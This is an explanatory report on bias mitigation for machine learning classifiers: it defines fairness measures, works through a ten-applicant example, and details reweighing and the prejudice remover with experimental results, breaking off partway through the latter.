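# Five bias mitigation methods for classifiers: reweighing, prejudice remover, adversarial debiasing, equality of opportunity and reject option classification

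## How unequal treatment by a classifier is measured

A classifier is a computer program that assigns cases to categories. Banks, employers and courts use classifiers to help decide who receives a loan, a job interview or release before trial. Bias mitigation methods reduce differences in how a classifier treats groups of people, such as men and women. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collected 341 publications on the subject. Reweighing, the prejudice remover, adversarial debiasing, equality of opportunity and reject option classification, which date from 2012 to 2018, are among the standard methods. Each reduces some numerical gap between groups, but there are several such gaps, and a method that closes one may leave another unchanged or even widen it. This report therefore explains the measures before the methods.

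### Learning from past decisions

Most classifiers learn from examples. An employer who wants a program to screen job applicants might train it on the files of past applicants. Each file holds features, such as education and the type of job, and a training label, which is 1 (or +) if the applicant got the job and 0 (or −) if not. Getting the job is the favourable outcome, meaning the result a person wants. A learning algorithm looks for patterns that connect features with labels. The resulting model uses a new applicant's features to calculate a score, which estimates the chance that the label would be positive. A cut-off then turns the score into a decision.

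The best cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting the wrong person is as bad as rejecting the wrong person, the best cut-off is one half, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. For lenders, the two mistakes are rarely equally bad. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), a much-used set of loan records, includes a cost table in which accepting a bad customer is five times worse than rejecting a good one. If p is the probability that an applicant is a good customer, accepting has an expected cost of 5(1 − p) and rejecting has an expected cost of p, so accepting has the lower expected cost only when p exceeds 5/6, or about 83%.

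None of these measures can show whether a past decision was made for a good reason or a prejudiced one. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives the example of an employment bureau that counts a match as successful if the company hired the applicant. The companies in the example systematically favoured white men for senior board posts, so a model that predicts the bureau's labels well will favour them too.

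Unequal treatment can also arise without prejudice. In another of their scenarios, a bank cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss. If such support is more common in some ethnic groups than in others, a model with access to ethnicity will use it as a stand-in, which makes its risk estimates more accurate. The practice is still unlawful. Barocas and his co-authors note in the textbook's *Introduction* that choosing a different label often replaces one source of bias with another. Performance reviews carry managers' biases, and arrests, the usual substitute for crimes, depend partly on whom the police choose to arrest.

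### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that should not unfairly influence a decision. It divides people into an advantaged group and a disadvantaged group, and the advantaged group receives the favourable outcome more often in the data. Deleting the protected attribute before training is an obvious way to try to correct a biased model.

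Leaving the protected attribute out of the data usually fails because other features reveal it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such features redundant encodings. Some are obvious. The census records in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) have a column for sex and another for "relationship", whose values include "Husband" and "Wife". More often, many features each reveal a little. Visits to Pinterest correlate only slightly with being female, but Barocas and colleagues point out that a typical browsing history contains many such slight correlations, which together identify a person's gender fairly well. Removing every correlated feature would also discard information that matters for the decision. For example, the age at which someone started programming correlates with gender, but it is also a reasonable guide to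 experience.

A small table from Kamiran and Calders shows the mechanism. It lists ten job applicants with the employer's decision as the label. The score is the probability of a positive label, in per cent, according to a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model that treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence. (The original table also gives ethnicity and highest degree.)

| Applicant | Sex | Job type | Label | Score (%) |
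|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Male | Board | + | 98 |
| M2 | Male | Board | + | 89 |
| M3 | Male | Board | + | 98 |
| M4 | Male | Healthcare | + | 69 |
| M5 | Male | Healthcare | − | 30 |
| F1 | Female | Education | − | 2 |
| F2 | Female | Education | − | 40 |
| F3 | Female | Healthcare | + | 76 |
| F4 | Female | Education | − | 2 |
| F5 | Female | Board | + | 93 |

The three applicants for education jobs are all women, and the employer rejected them all. A rule that doesn't use sex could accept everyone who applied for a board or healthcare job and reject everyone who applied for an education job. This rule matches nine of the ten labels, and it accepts all five men and only two of the five women. The gap between their acceptance rates is 60 percentage points, compared with 40 in the employer's decisions. This example is too small to generalize from, but in experiments on real data Kamiran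 and Calders also found that removing the attribute does not always remove the discrimination.

### Comparing selection rates

The simplest measures look only at who receives the favourable outcome. Write A for a person's group, with a for the advantaged and d for the disadvantaged group, Y for the true label and Ŷ for the classifier's decision, where 1 is the favourable outcome. The selection rate of group g is the share of its members who receive that outcome:

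selection rate of g = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = g)

The vertical bar means "among people for whom". Demographic parity holds when the groups have equal selection rates, and the demographic parity gap is the distance from that state:

demographic parity gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = d)

The same formula measures the gap in a dataset when labels replace decisions. Among the ten applicants it is 4/5 − 2/5, or 40 percentage points. Kamiran and Calders call this "discrimination", and they chose a difference because the standard statistical test for unequal hiring rates also starts from the difference between the two proportions. Other papers call it the statistical parity difference or the Calders-Verwer score. Many papers subtract in the opposite order, and *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) drops the sign,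 so a negative number in one paper can be the same result as a positive number in another.

Some papers divide instead of subtracting. In the documentation of AIF360, short for AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM that most comparisons of methods use, the formula is:

disparate impact ratio = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = d) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)

A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and the ten applicants have a ratio of 0.5. Differences and ratios can give different impressions. Selection rates of 2% and 1% are only one percentage point apart, but their ratio is also 0.5. Researchers often treat any ratio above 0.8 as fair, after the "four-fifths rule" in United States employment regulation. *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to another open-source toolkit, Fairlearn, calls this wrong in many scenarios because the rule is a test for initial evidence of discrimination in one area of law, and passing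 it does not show that a model is fair or legal.

### Comparing error rates

Selection rates take no account of whether the decisions were right. Two further rates do:

true positive rate of g = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = g)

false positive rate of g = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = g)

In lending, the first is the share of people who would repay and who get the loan. The second is the share of people who would default and get the loan anyway. Hardt and colleagues built two criteria from these rates. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The matching measure for the first criterion is:

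equal opportunity gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = d)

For equalized odds, papers need to squeeze two differences into one number. The usual choice is the average odds difference, which Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, the paper that introduced the toolkit, describe as the mean of the difference in false positive rates and the difference in true positive rates. The formula in the AIF360 documentation keeps the signs and subtracts the advantaged group's rates from the disadvantaged group's:

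average odds difference = ½ [(FPR of d − FPR of a) + (TPR of d − TPR of a)]

Averaging the two differences can hide unequal treatment. If one is +20 points and the other is −20, the average is zero although the classifier violates both conditions of equalized odds. Chen and colleagues therefore average the absolute values, and Fairlearn reports the larger of the two differences.

COMPAS is a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide on release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores with new arrests over the following two years. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had received a medium or high risk score. ProPublica, a news organisation, called these false positive rates because it counted reoffending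 as the positive outcome. If a low-risk rating is instead counted as the favourable outcome, the same figures give true positive rates of 55.1% and 76.5%, an equal opportunity gap of about 21 points. Barocas and colleagues warn that this reversal often causes confusion. A medium or high score meant nearly the same thing in both groups, since 63% of the black and 59% of the white defendants who received one were arrested again. Scores that mean the same in every group, called calibrated scores, generally cannot also satisfy equalized odds.

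### How the criteria disagree

The ten applicants are enough to separate all these measures. The next table applies three hiring rules to them. The first two use a single cut-off for everyone, and the third accepts the four highest-scoring applicants of each sex. (F1 and F4 tie for the fourth place among the women, and it makes no difference which of them gets it.)

| | Cut-off of 50 | Cut-off of 80 | Top four of each sex |
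|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, men and women | 80%, 40% | 60%, 20% | 80%, 80% |
| True positive rate, men and women | 100%, 100% | 75%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| False positive rate, men and women | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 67% |
| Demographic parity gap | 40 points | 40 points | 0 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0 | 25 points | 0 |
| Average odds difference | 0 | −12.5 points | +33.3 points |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
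| Decisions that match the label | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

With a cut-off of 50, the classifier reproduces every label, so its equal opportunity gap is zero and its demographic parity gap is 40 points, the same as in the original decisions. Raising the cut-off to 80 leaves the demographic parity gap at 40 points, but the employer now rejects one of the four men and one of the two women with positive labels, so the equal opportunity gap rises to 25 points. The third rule satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity but fails equalized odds, because it accepts two of the three women with negative labels and rejects the one man with a negative label.

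Hardt and colleagues make two objections to demographic parity. A perfectly accurate classifier violates it whenever the groups differ in their share of positive labels, and an employer can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it hires the same percentage of each. Barocas and colleagues add that the carelessly chosen hires will do worse in the job, giving their group a bad track record that seems to justify further discrimination.

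Equal opportunity also has a weakness, because it treats the labels as correct. The classifier with a cut-off of 50 gets a perfect result because it is compared with the employer's own record. The employer rejected F2, whose score of 40 is higher than the rejected man's 30. If prejudice kept her out, her label is wrong, and an equal opportunity gap of zero shows only that the classifier reproduced the prejudice. Fairlearn therefore suggests demographic parity where the data are known to contain bias, and equal opportunity where the labels are useful and extra false positives do little harm. By that standard, equal opportunity suits loan repayment much better than hiring, because a repayment label records what the borrower did, while a hiring label records someone else's decision.

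Another objection to equalizing error rates applies even when the labels are sound. If the groups differ in their share of positive labels, the most accurate classifier will generally have different error rates for each group, and equalizing them makes the classifier worse for some group than it needs to be. Barocas and colleagues answer that unequal error rates matter because they show who is harmed by mistakes. Publishing them also gives decision makers a reason to collect better data on the group with more errors.

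Demographic parity is the most common fairness measure in the research. Hort and colleagues counted 136 publications that report the difference in selection rates and 60 that report the ratio, compared with 91 that report equal opportunity and 51 that report equalized odds. Of the publications with experiments, 45% used a single fairness measure. The evidence from ten applicants suggests that one measure is too few.

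### Three points of intervention

A developer can try to reduce any of these gaps by changing the training data (pre-processing), the training procedure (in-processing) or the predictions of a trained model (post-processing). Methods of all three kinds are compared with the base classifier, the ordinary model without the method.

Reweighing is a pre-processing method that weights each training example by its group and label so that the two are statistically independent in the weighted data. The prejudice remover works during training by adding a penalty to the training objective for predictions that depend on the protected attribute. Adversarial debiasing also works during training. A second model tries to predict the protected attribute from the classifier's output, and the classifier is penalised when that prediction succeeds. Equality of opportunity is a post-processing method that uses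 a different score cut-off for each group so that their true positive rates are equal. Reject option classification, also a post-processing method, changes decisions only near the cut-off, where predictions are least certain. There it gives the favourable outcome to members of the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable outcome to members of the advantaged group.

Bellamy and colleagues note that post-processing is easy to apply to an existing classifier because the classifier doesn't need retraining. The method of Hardt and colleagues uses only the score and the person's group at the moment of decision. Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid using the group at that point. They think it contradictory to consult the protected attribute to ensure that decisions do not depend on it, and they warn that an organisation may have to answer for doing so in court. Reweighing uses the attribute during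 learning but does not need it afterwards.

### The three standard datasets

Researchers test these methods on a few public datasets. Of the 324 publications with experiments in the survey by Hort and colleagues, 77% used Adult, 51% used COMPAS and 30% used German Credit.

The Adult dataset holds 48,842 records from the 1994 United States census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The protected attributes are sex and race. Chen and colleagues report that 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners.

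ProPublica assembled the COMPAS dataset in Broward County, covering defendants who received scores in 2013 and 2014. The task is to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The favourable outcome is no new arrest, and the protected attributes are race and sex. ProPublica used 6,172 people in some analyses and 7,214 in others.

German Credit describes 1,000 bank customers, and the task is to predict whether each is a good or bad credit risk. The protected attributes are age and sex, though the UCI Machine Learning Repository combines sex with marital status in one column. The repository also hosts *South German Credit* (2019), which dates the loans to 1973 to 1975 and corrects severe coding errors in the version that most papers use.

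## Reweighing the training examples

Reweighing changes how much each training example counts but leaves its features and label unchanged. Kamiran and Calders developed it as a less intrusive alternative to "massaging", their technique of changing the labels of selected people before training. It gives more weight to positive examples in the disadvantaged group and less to those in the advantaged group, so that the favourable outcome is equally common in both once the weights are applied. Training on the weighted data can narrow the gap between the groups in the model's predictions. How much of the gap remains depends on the learning algorithm, the features, and whether the model is allowed to use the protected attribute when making decisions.

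### The weights

The method sorts the training examples into four cells, one for each combination of group and label. Every example in a cell gets the same weight:

W(g, y) = P(A = g) × P(Y = y) / P(A = g, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of the data that the cell would hold if group and label were independent, and the denominator is the share it actually holds. Cells that are rarer than independence implies get weights above 1, and more common cells get weights below 1. The algorithm counts the examples in each cell, computes the four weights, attaches them to the examples and passes the weighted data to an ordinary learning algorithm. Reweighing has no settings to tune.

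Half of the ten applicants are women and 60% of all applicants have a positive label, so if sex and label were independent, 30% of the applicants would be women with positive labels. The actual share is 20%, so each of these women gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5.

| Cell | People | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight | People × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, + | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
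| Women, − | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, + | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, − | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

In the weighted data each sex has a positive rate of 60%, so the demographic parity gap in the labels falls from 40 percentage points to zero. The overall positive rate stays at 60%. Kamiran and Calders wanted to keep the overall rate fixed because a bank or university can often offer only a limited number of loans or places.

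Naive Bayes classifiers and decision trees add up the weights where they would otherwise count people. Models that learn by minimising a loss, a number that grows with their errors, multiply each example's loss by its weight. In both cases, a woman with a positive label counts twice as much in training as a man with one (1.5 against 0.75).

### From weights to cut-offs

If the model has sex as a feature, the weights have a simple effect on its scores. Take all women with the same other features, and let p be the share of them with a positive label. Their odds of a positive label are p/(1 − p). In the weighted data each positive counts 1.5 and each negative counts 0.67, so the odds become 1.5/0.67 = 2.25 times as large. For men the multiplier is 0.75/2 = 0.375. In general it depends only on two positive rates:

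multiplier for group g = odds of a positive label overall / odds of a positive label in g

For women this is 1.5/0.67, or about 2.25, and for men it is 1.5/4, or 0.375. A model with a cut-off of one half accepts anyone whose weighted odds are at least 1. A woman therefore needs original odds of 1/2.25, a probability of about 0.31, and a man needs odds of 1/0.375, a probability of about 0.73. Reweighing has in effect given each group its own threshold, though no one chose either. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) states the same identity in logarithms and gives the conditions under which it holds, which are a large sample and a logistic regression that has the right form and no penalty on its coefficients.

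If the scores in the table of applicants were exact probabilities, the new cut-offs would admit F2, whose score is 40, and turn away M4, whose score is 69. Three of the five women and three of the five men would get the job. Massaging picks the same two people because it relabels the highest-scoring rejected woman and the lowest-scoring accepted man.

### Why a gap can remain

Equal positive rates in the weighted data do not guarantee equal selection rates. The weights balance the average label in each group, but a selection rate depends on how many people score above the cut-off. If a feature fully determines the label, the odds of a positive label are zero or infinite, and reweighing cannot change them.

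A very simple model shows this. It scores each applicant by the weighted share of positive labels among applicants of the same sex and job type. The three women who applied for education jobs all have negative labels, so their score is zero with or without weights. The two men in healthcare have one positive and one negative label, so the weights lower their score from 50% to 0.75/2.75, or 27%, and the model rejects both. It accepts three men and two women, which leaves a gap of 20 points between their acceptance rates, and the weights don't improve the outcome for any woman.

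Kamiran and Calders prefer that the model not use sex when it makes decisions. If the lookup uses only the job type, the score for healthcare applicants falls from 67% to 2.25/4.25, or 53%. This is still above one half, so the model still accepts all five men and two of the women, and the gap remains at 60 points. The same four weights have produced gaps of 0, 20 and 60 points with three different models.

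In a model without the protected attribute, the weights can act only through features that correlate with it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied methods that use the attribute in training but hide it afterwards, as reweighing does here. They showed that such methods still treat the groups differently, though indirectly, and that when other features partly reveal the group, they also discriminate between members of the same group. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) recounts their example of admissions to a graduate programme in computer science. A model that could not use gender favoured applicants to subfields that more women had chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to machine learning. This would hurt a woman who applied in machine learning and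 help a man who applied in human-computer interaction.

### The original experiments

Kamiran and Calders tested their techniques mainly on three datasets. In Adult, which they call Census Income, the gap between men and women in the share of high earners is 19.45 percentage points. They kept 60,420 records from the 2001 Dutch census, with sex as the protected attribute and a prestigious occupation as the favourable outcome. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 communities in the United States. They divided these by their share of black residents and predicted whether violent crime was high or low.

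They used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, repeating until each part has been the test set. They gave weights or new labels only to the training parts. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with the original, possibly prejudiced decisions, so a method that corrects an unjust label loses accuracy. The two authors accepted this because any alternative would require assumptions about which labels were wrong.

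Their first experiment tested whether deleting the protected attribute is enough to remove bias. The table gives the demographic parity gap, in percentage points, of a decision tree trained on unaltered data.

| Dataset | With the attribute | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| Adult | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| Communities and Crime | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch census | 34.91 | 17.92 |

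Deleting the attribute halved the gap on the Dutch data but barely changed it on the others. On Adult, where the "relationship" column still reveals many people's sex, the gap grew slightly.

The main experiment combined five ways of preparing the data with five learners. The data was prepared by reweighing, two versions of massaging and two kinds of resampling. The learners were naive Bayes, a decision tree, and nearest-neighbour classifiers using one, three or seven neighbours. Uniform sampling copies or drops records at random within each cell until the cell reaches its weighted size. Preferential sampling instead copies or drops the records closest to the decision boundary.

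Almost every combination gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the gap than deleting sex and the columns most correlated with it. Massaging and preferential sampling did best. On Adult, preferential sampling with a decision tree cut the gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Reweighing and uniform sampling did less well but still gave reasonable results, and reweighing kept accuracy high. Massaging and preferential sampling probably did better because they concentrate on borderline people, whose decisions are easiest to change, whereas reweighing treats everyone in a cell alike. The gap also fell further with unstable learners such as decision trees, whose predictions change a lot when the training data change a little.

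### Who bears the cost

Later tests have also found that reweighing reduces gaps but doesn't eliminate them. In the simulated data of *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025), it improved fairness slightly in most scenarios, but the fairness measures stayed a little away from zero.

In *Measuring Unfairness through Game-Theoretic Interpretability*, Cesaro and Cozman (2019) trained three kinds of classifier on four datasets, with and without reweighing, and examined them with SHAP, a technique that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. In a logistic regression on Adult, being white raised the predicted chance of a high income before reweighing, and being non-white raised it afterwards. The odds multiplier explains the reversal, because features such as education account for part of the gap between the groups, and the model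 can offset them only through the weight it puts on race. In several of their tests the equal opportunity gap changed sign, though the disparate impact ratio never rose above 1. In those tests, truly positive members of the disadvantaged group had a better chance of being selected than those of the advantaged group, although the disadvantaged group as a whole still had the lower selection rate.

Ionescu and colleagues measured how reweighing affects two groups in simulated sets of 10,000 records. An event, such as an illness that a clinic wants to detect, occurred in 10% of one group and in 7%, 10% or 13.5% of the other. They repeated each of six conditions 3,000 times. With logistic regression, reweighing roughly halved the demographic parity gap, from 3.8 to 1.7 points when the second group had the lower rate and from 4.1 to 2.1 when it had the higher rate. The equal opportunity gap, which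 equals the difference between the groups' shares of missed cases, fell much further, from 15.8 to 2.6 points and from 10.3 to 2.1, respectively.

Part of that improvement came from missing more cases in the group with the higher rate. When this group made up a fifth of the records, the share of its cases that were missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. This rise accounted for roughly three quarters of the narrowing. When the group was the majority, the share rose by only 2 percentage points. The difference again comes from the multiplier, which moves each group towards the overall positive rate. That rate is close to the larger group's, so the smaller group has further to move.

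Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points with all six classifiers tested, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the harm. With a decision tree, reweighing could even create a gap between the groups' miss rates. When the higher-rate group was a minority, the gap was only 0.3 points before reweighing and 4.3 points afterwards, in the other direction.

These simulations assume that every label is correct. Ionescu and colleagues point out that the conclusion can reverse if some labels are wrong. For example, clinics screen some ethnic minority mothers less often for postpartum depression, so the records may undercount their cases, and raising their predicted risk may correct an error. The models also used group membership as a feature, and Ionescu and colleagues expect the effects to be less predictable without it.

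### Limits of the weighting scheme

The original method handles one protected attribute with two values. Kamiran and Calders note that an attribute with more values can be merged into two groups, but the weights may then also help people who were already favoured. If an employer favours white women and rejects black women, women as a whole may still be at a disadvantage, and weights based on sex alone would help both. The weights also remove the whole gap in the labels, including any part with an acceptable explanation. Kamiran and Calders give the example of a car insurer that refuses more men than women because more men have had several accidents.

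Using several attributes at once creates many small cells, where the formula becomes unstable. Even in the ten-applicant example, the one rejected man, M5, has a weight of 2, which is 40% of the men's total of 5. If a cell is empty, the formula divides by zero. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, warn that the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and that reweighting and resampling may then be poor choices. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) instead sets the penalty for errors on each individual case so that the resulting cut-offs meet a fairness target.

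Han and colleagues tested a variant that also balances the two labels. It was among the best of eight methods at classifying tweets as happy or sad without favouring a dialect, even when one label made up 90% of the data. When the task was to rate the mood of Facebook posts on a continuous scale, it made almost no difference to accuracy or fairness.

Some learners cannot use weights. AIF360's version of reweighing changes only the instance weights in the dataset, so a learner that ignores them produces the same model as before. For such learners, Kamiran and Calders offer uniform sampling. For the ten applicants, it draws three women with positive labels, two women with negative labels, three men with positive labels and two men with negative labels. Later methods adjust the weights while the model trains, as *LiLAW* (2025) describes.

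### Large neural networks

Weights make some training errors count more than others, so they have little effect on a model that fits every training label, as large neural networks often can. Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, weighting one class up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After enough passes through the data, the effect disappeared for most weights. Networks trained with different weights agreed with each other about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

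An L2 penalty, which keeps the network's parameters small, restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Dropping examples from one class also had a lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton found it odd that a weight's effect should depend on an unrelated penalty, and asked how a developer could choose the penalty in a principled way.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that if a straight line can separate the classes, training moves a simple model towards the line that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Weights change how fast the model gets there but not where it ends up. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain that a weight of 3 is the same as three copies of an example, and extra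 copies at the same point do not move the line. Xu and colleagues also showed that the weights still affect the final model when no line separates the classes.

Wang and colleagues blamed the loss function rather than the size of the network. The usual losses shrink exponentially as an example moves away from the boundary, so the nearest examples soon dominate, whatever their weights. The weights keep their influence if the loss shrinks more slowly, as a power of the distance. In their experiments with neural networks, this slower loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over the usual weighted loss.

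*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examines when ordinary weights are good enough. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. Their theory implies that the weighted and unweighted networks end up the same if training continues, so a developer who wants the benefit of weighting should stop early.

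Many developers now retrain only the last layer of a large network, which leaves far fewer parameters to fit. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) showed that weights still work in this setting but need to be larger than the usual rule suggests. If a fifth of the examples belong to the rare class, the usual weight for that class is 4. With one parameter for every five examples, the paper's formula gives 7. With too many parameters for the data, no weight makes the two error rates equal. If the parameters are few enough, the right weight also works better than dropping examples. Dropping examples does better in networks that fit every training example, where earlier researchers found that extra weight on the minority group failed, according to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026).

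These findings apply to only some uses of reweighing. Most of the experiments weight classes rather than combinations of group and label, though the mechanism is the same. Logistic regression on a dataset like Adult cannot fit every label, so the weights keep their effect. Weights also work under the conditions Han and colleagues used, which were small networks on top of a fixed language model, with training stopped early. Ionescu and colleagues found nearly the same effects in a small neural network as in logistic regression. Reweighing is unlikely to change much when a developer trains a large network until it fits all its data, unless they also use a penalty. *STaR-DRO* (2026) describes a method that shifts weight towards groups with high losses. It treats the strength of weight decay, a close relative of the L2 penalty, as part of the fairness method and recommends values between 0.05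 and 0.15.

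## The prejudice remover penalty

Reweighing can leave a gap in the predictions because the weights affect them only indirectly. The prejudice remover acts on the predictions directly, through a penalty that grows with their statistical dependence on the protected attribute. A setting called η (eta) controls how heavily the penalty is weighted relative to accuracy. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, built the penalty into logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. In census data, the prejudice remover narrowed the gap between men and women but lost much accuracy, and an older method did better. Its inventors later traced much of the problem to the fact that the penalty works on probabilities, while people receive yes-or-no decisions.

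### Three causes of unfairness

Kamishima and colleagues distinguish three causes of unfairness in a classifier: prejudice, underestimation and negative legacy.

Prejudice is a statistical dependence on the protected attribute, and it can be direct, indirect or latent. A model has direct prejudice if it uses the protected attribute as an input. It has indirect prejudice if its predictions depend on the attribute, whether or not the attribute is an input, for example because a person's address reveals their race. Latent prejudice is a dependence between the attribute and the other features, even if it doesn't affect the predictions.

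Underestimation occurs when a model trained on limited data predicts favourable outcomes for a group less often than they occur in the data. In the Adult records, for example, the share of high earners is 19 percentage points higher among men than among women. A naive Bayes classifier trained on these records widened the gap to 34 points, or 28 points when trained without the sex column. High-earning women are rare in the data, and learning algorithms tend to discard rare patterns to generalise.

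Negative legacy is unfair sampling or labelling in the training data. For example, a bank that refused minority applicants without assessing them has few records of them, and one that turned away good customers has wrong labels for them.

The prejudice remover targets only indirect prejudice. Deleting the sensitive attribute is enough to remove direct prejudice, and few laws require the removal of latent prejudice. Negative legacy is hard to detect from the data alone, and correcting it requires extra information, such as a small set of fairly labelled records. The 2012 experiments measured underestimation, but the penalty does not address it. Removing indirect prejudice means making predictions independent of the group, which is demographic parity.

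### The prejudice index

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Kamishima and colleagues call the mutual information between outcome and group the prejudice index:

PI = Σ P(A = g, Y = y) × ln [ P(A = g, Y = y) / (P(A = g) × P(Y = y)) ]

The sum runs over the four combinations of group and outcome. The result is in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and it is zero only if outcome and group are independent. The ratio in the brackets is the inverse of the reweighing weight for the same cell. For the labels of the ten applicants, the calculation is:

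| Cell | Actual share | Share if independent | Logarithm of the ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, + | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.405 | −0.0811 |
| Women, − | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.405 | 0.1216 |
| Men, + | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.288 | 0.1151 |
| Men, − | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.693 | −0.0693 |
| Total | | | | 0.0863 |

Dividing the index by the geometric mean of the two variables' entropies gives a normalised version that runs from 0 to 1. Entropy measures how uncertain each variable is on its own. The entropies here are 0.673 for the label and 0.693 for sex, so the normalised index is 0.126.

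The index falls faster than the gap. If the employer had hired 70% of the men and 50% of the women, the gap would have halved to 20 points, but the index would have fallen to 0.021, about a quarter of its former value. A penalty based on the index therefore has less effect as the groups' hiring rates converge, and closing the last few points takes a large η.

### The objective

Training minimises the sum of three terms:

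objective = − Σ ln M(yᵢ | xᵢ, gᵢ) + η × R + (λ/2) × Σ ‖w_g‖²

M(y | x, g) is the probability that the model gives to label y for a person with features x in group g. The first term is the negative log-likelihood, which is small when the model gives a high probability to each person's actual label. A score of 98% for someone with a positive label adds 0.02, and a score of 69% adds 0.37. The last term is an L2 penalty. Kamishima and colleagues fixed λ at 1 because changing it made little difference.

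Each group has its own weight vector, w_g, so years of education can count differently for men and for women. The model is in effect two logistic regressions connected only by the middle term, so it needs to know a person's group to make a decision. It therefore has direct prejudice as its inventors define it, and it raises the legal concern that led Kamiran and Calders to avoid using the attribute when making decisions.

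The middle term, R, is the prejudice remover. Computing it requires the average probability of each outcome in each group. An exact answer would average the model's output over every possible combination of features, which takes too long when there are many. An earlier version used the prediction for one imaginary person with the group's average features, and the approximation was poor. The 2012 version averages the predictions for the real people in the training data:

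P̂(y | g) ≈ average of M(y | xᵢ, g) over the people in group g

P̂(y) is the same average over everyone. The penalty is then:

R = Σᵢ Σ_y M(y | xᵢ, gᵢ) × ln [ P̂(y | gᵢ) / P̂(y) ]

The penalty, R, equals the number of people times the prejudice index of the model's probabilities. The ten applicants' average score is 76.8% for men, 42.6% for women and 59.7% overall, which gives R = 0.62, or 0.062 per person. M1, a man with a score of 98, adds 0.24 to the total, and F1, a woman with a score of 2, adds 0.34. F5, a woman with a score of 93, subtracts 0.29 because her score goes against the pattern of women scoring lower. Training can reduce R by raising women's scores or by lowering men's. Unlike reweighing, the penalty does not hold the overall positive rate steady.

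Training starts from the weights of two ordinary logistic regressions, one fitted to each group, and minimizes the objective using its gradient. The penalty can be added to any model that predicts probabilities and is trained with gradients.

### The Adult experiment

Kamishima and colleagues tested the method on 16,281 records from the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute and 13 other features, using five-fold cross-validation. They compared it mainly with a method by Calders and Verwer that trains a separate naive Bayes model for each sex. That method then adjusts the counts of positive and negative labels for each sex in small steps until the gap in the model's decisions disappears, aiming to keep the total number of positive decisions close to the number of positive labels in the data.

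| Method | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Normalised prejudice index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85.1% | 18.9 | 0.052 |
| Logistic regression without sex | 85.0% | 18.4 | 0.049 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 5 | 84.2% | 14.3 | 0.042 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 15 | 80.1% | 5.0 | 0.024 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 30 | 76.9% | 1.0 | 0.017 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.2% | 33.2 | 0.112 |
| Two-model naive Bayes | 81.3% | −0.2 | 0.000004 |

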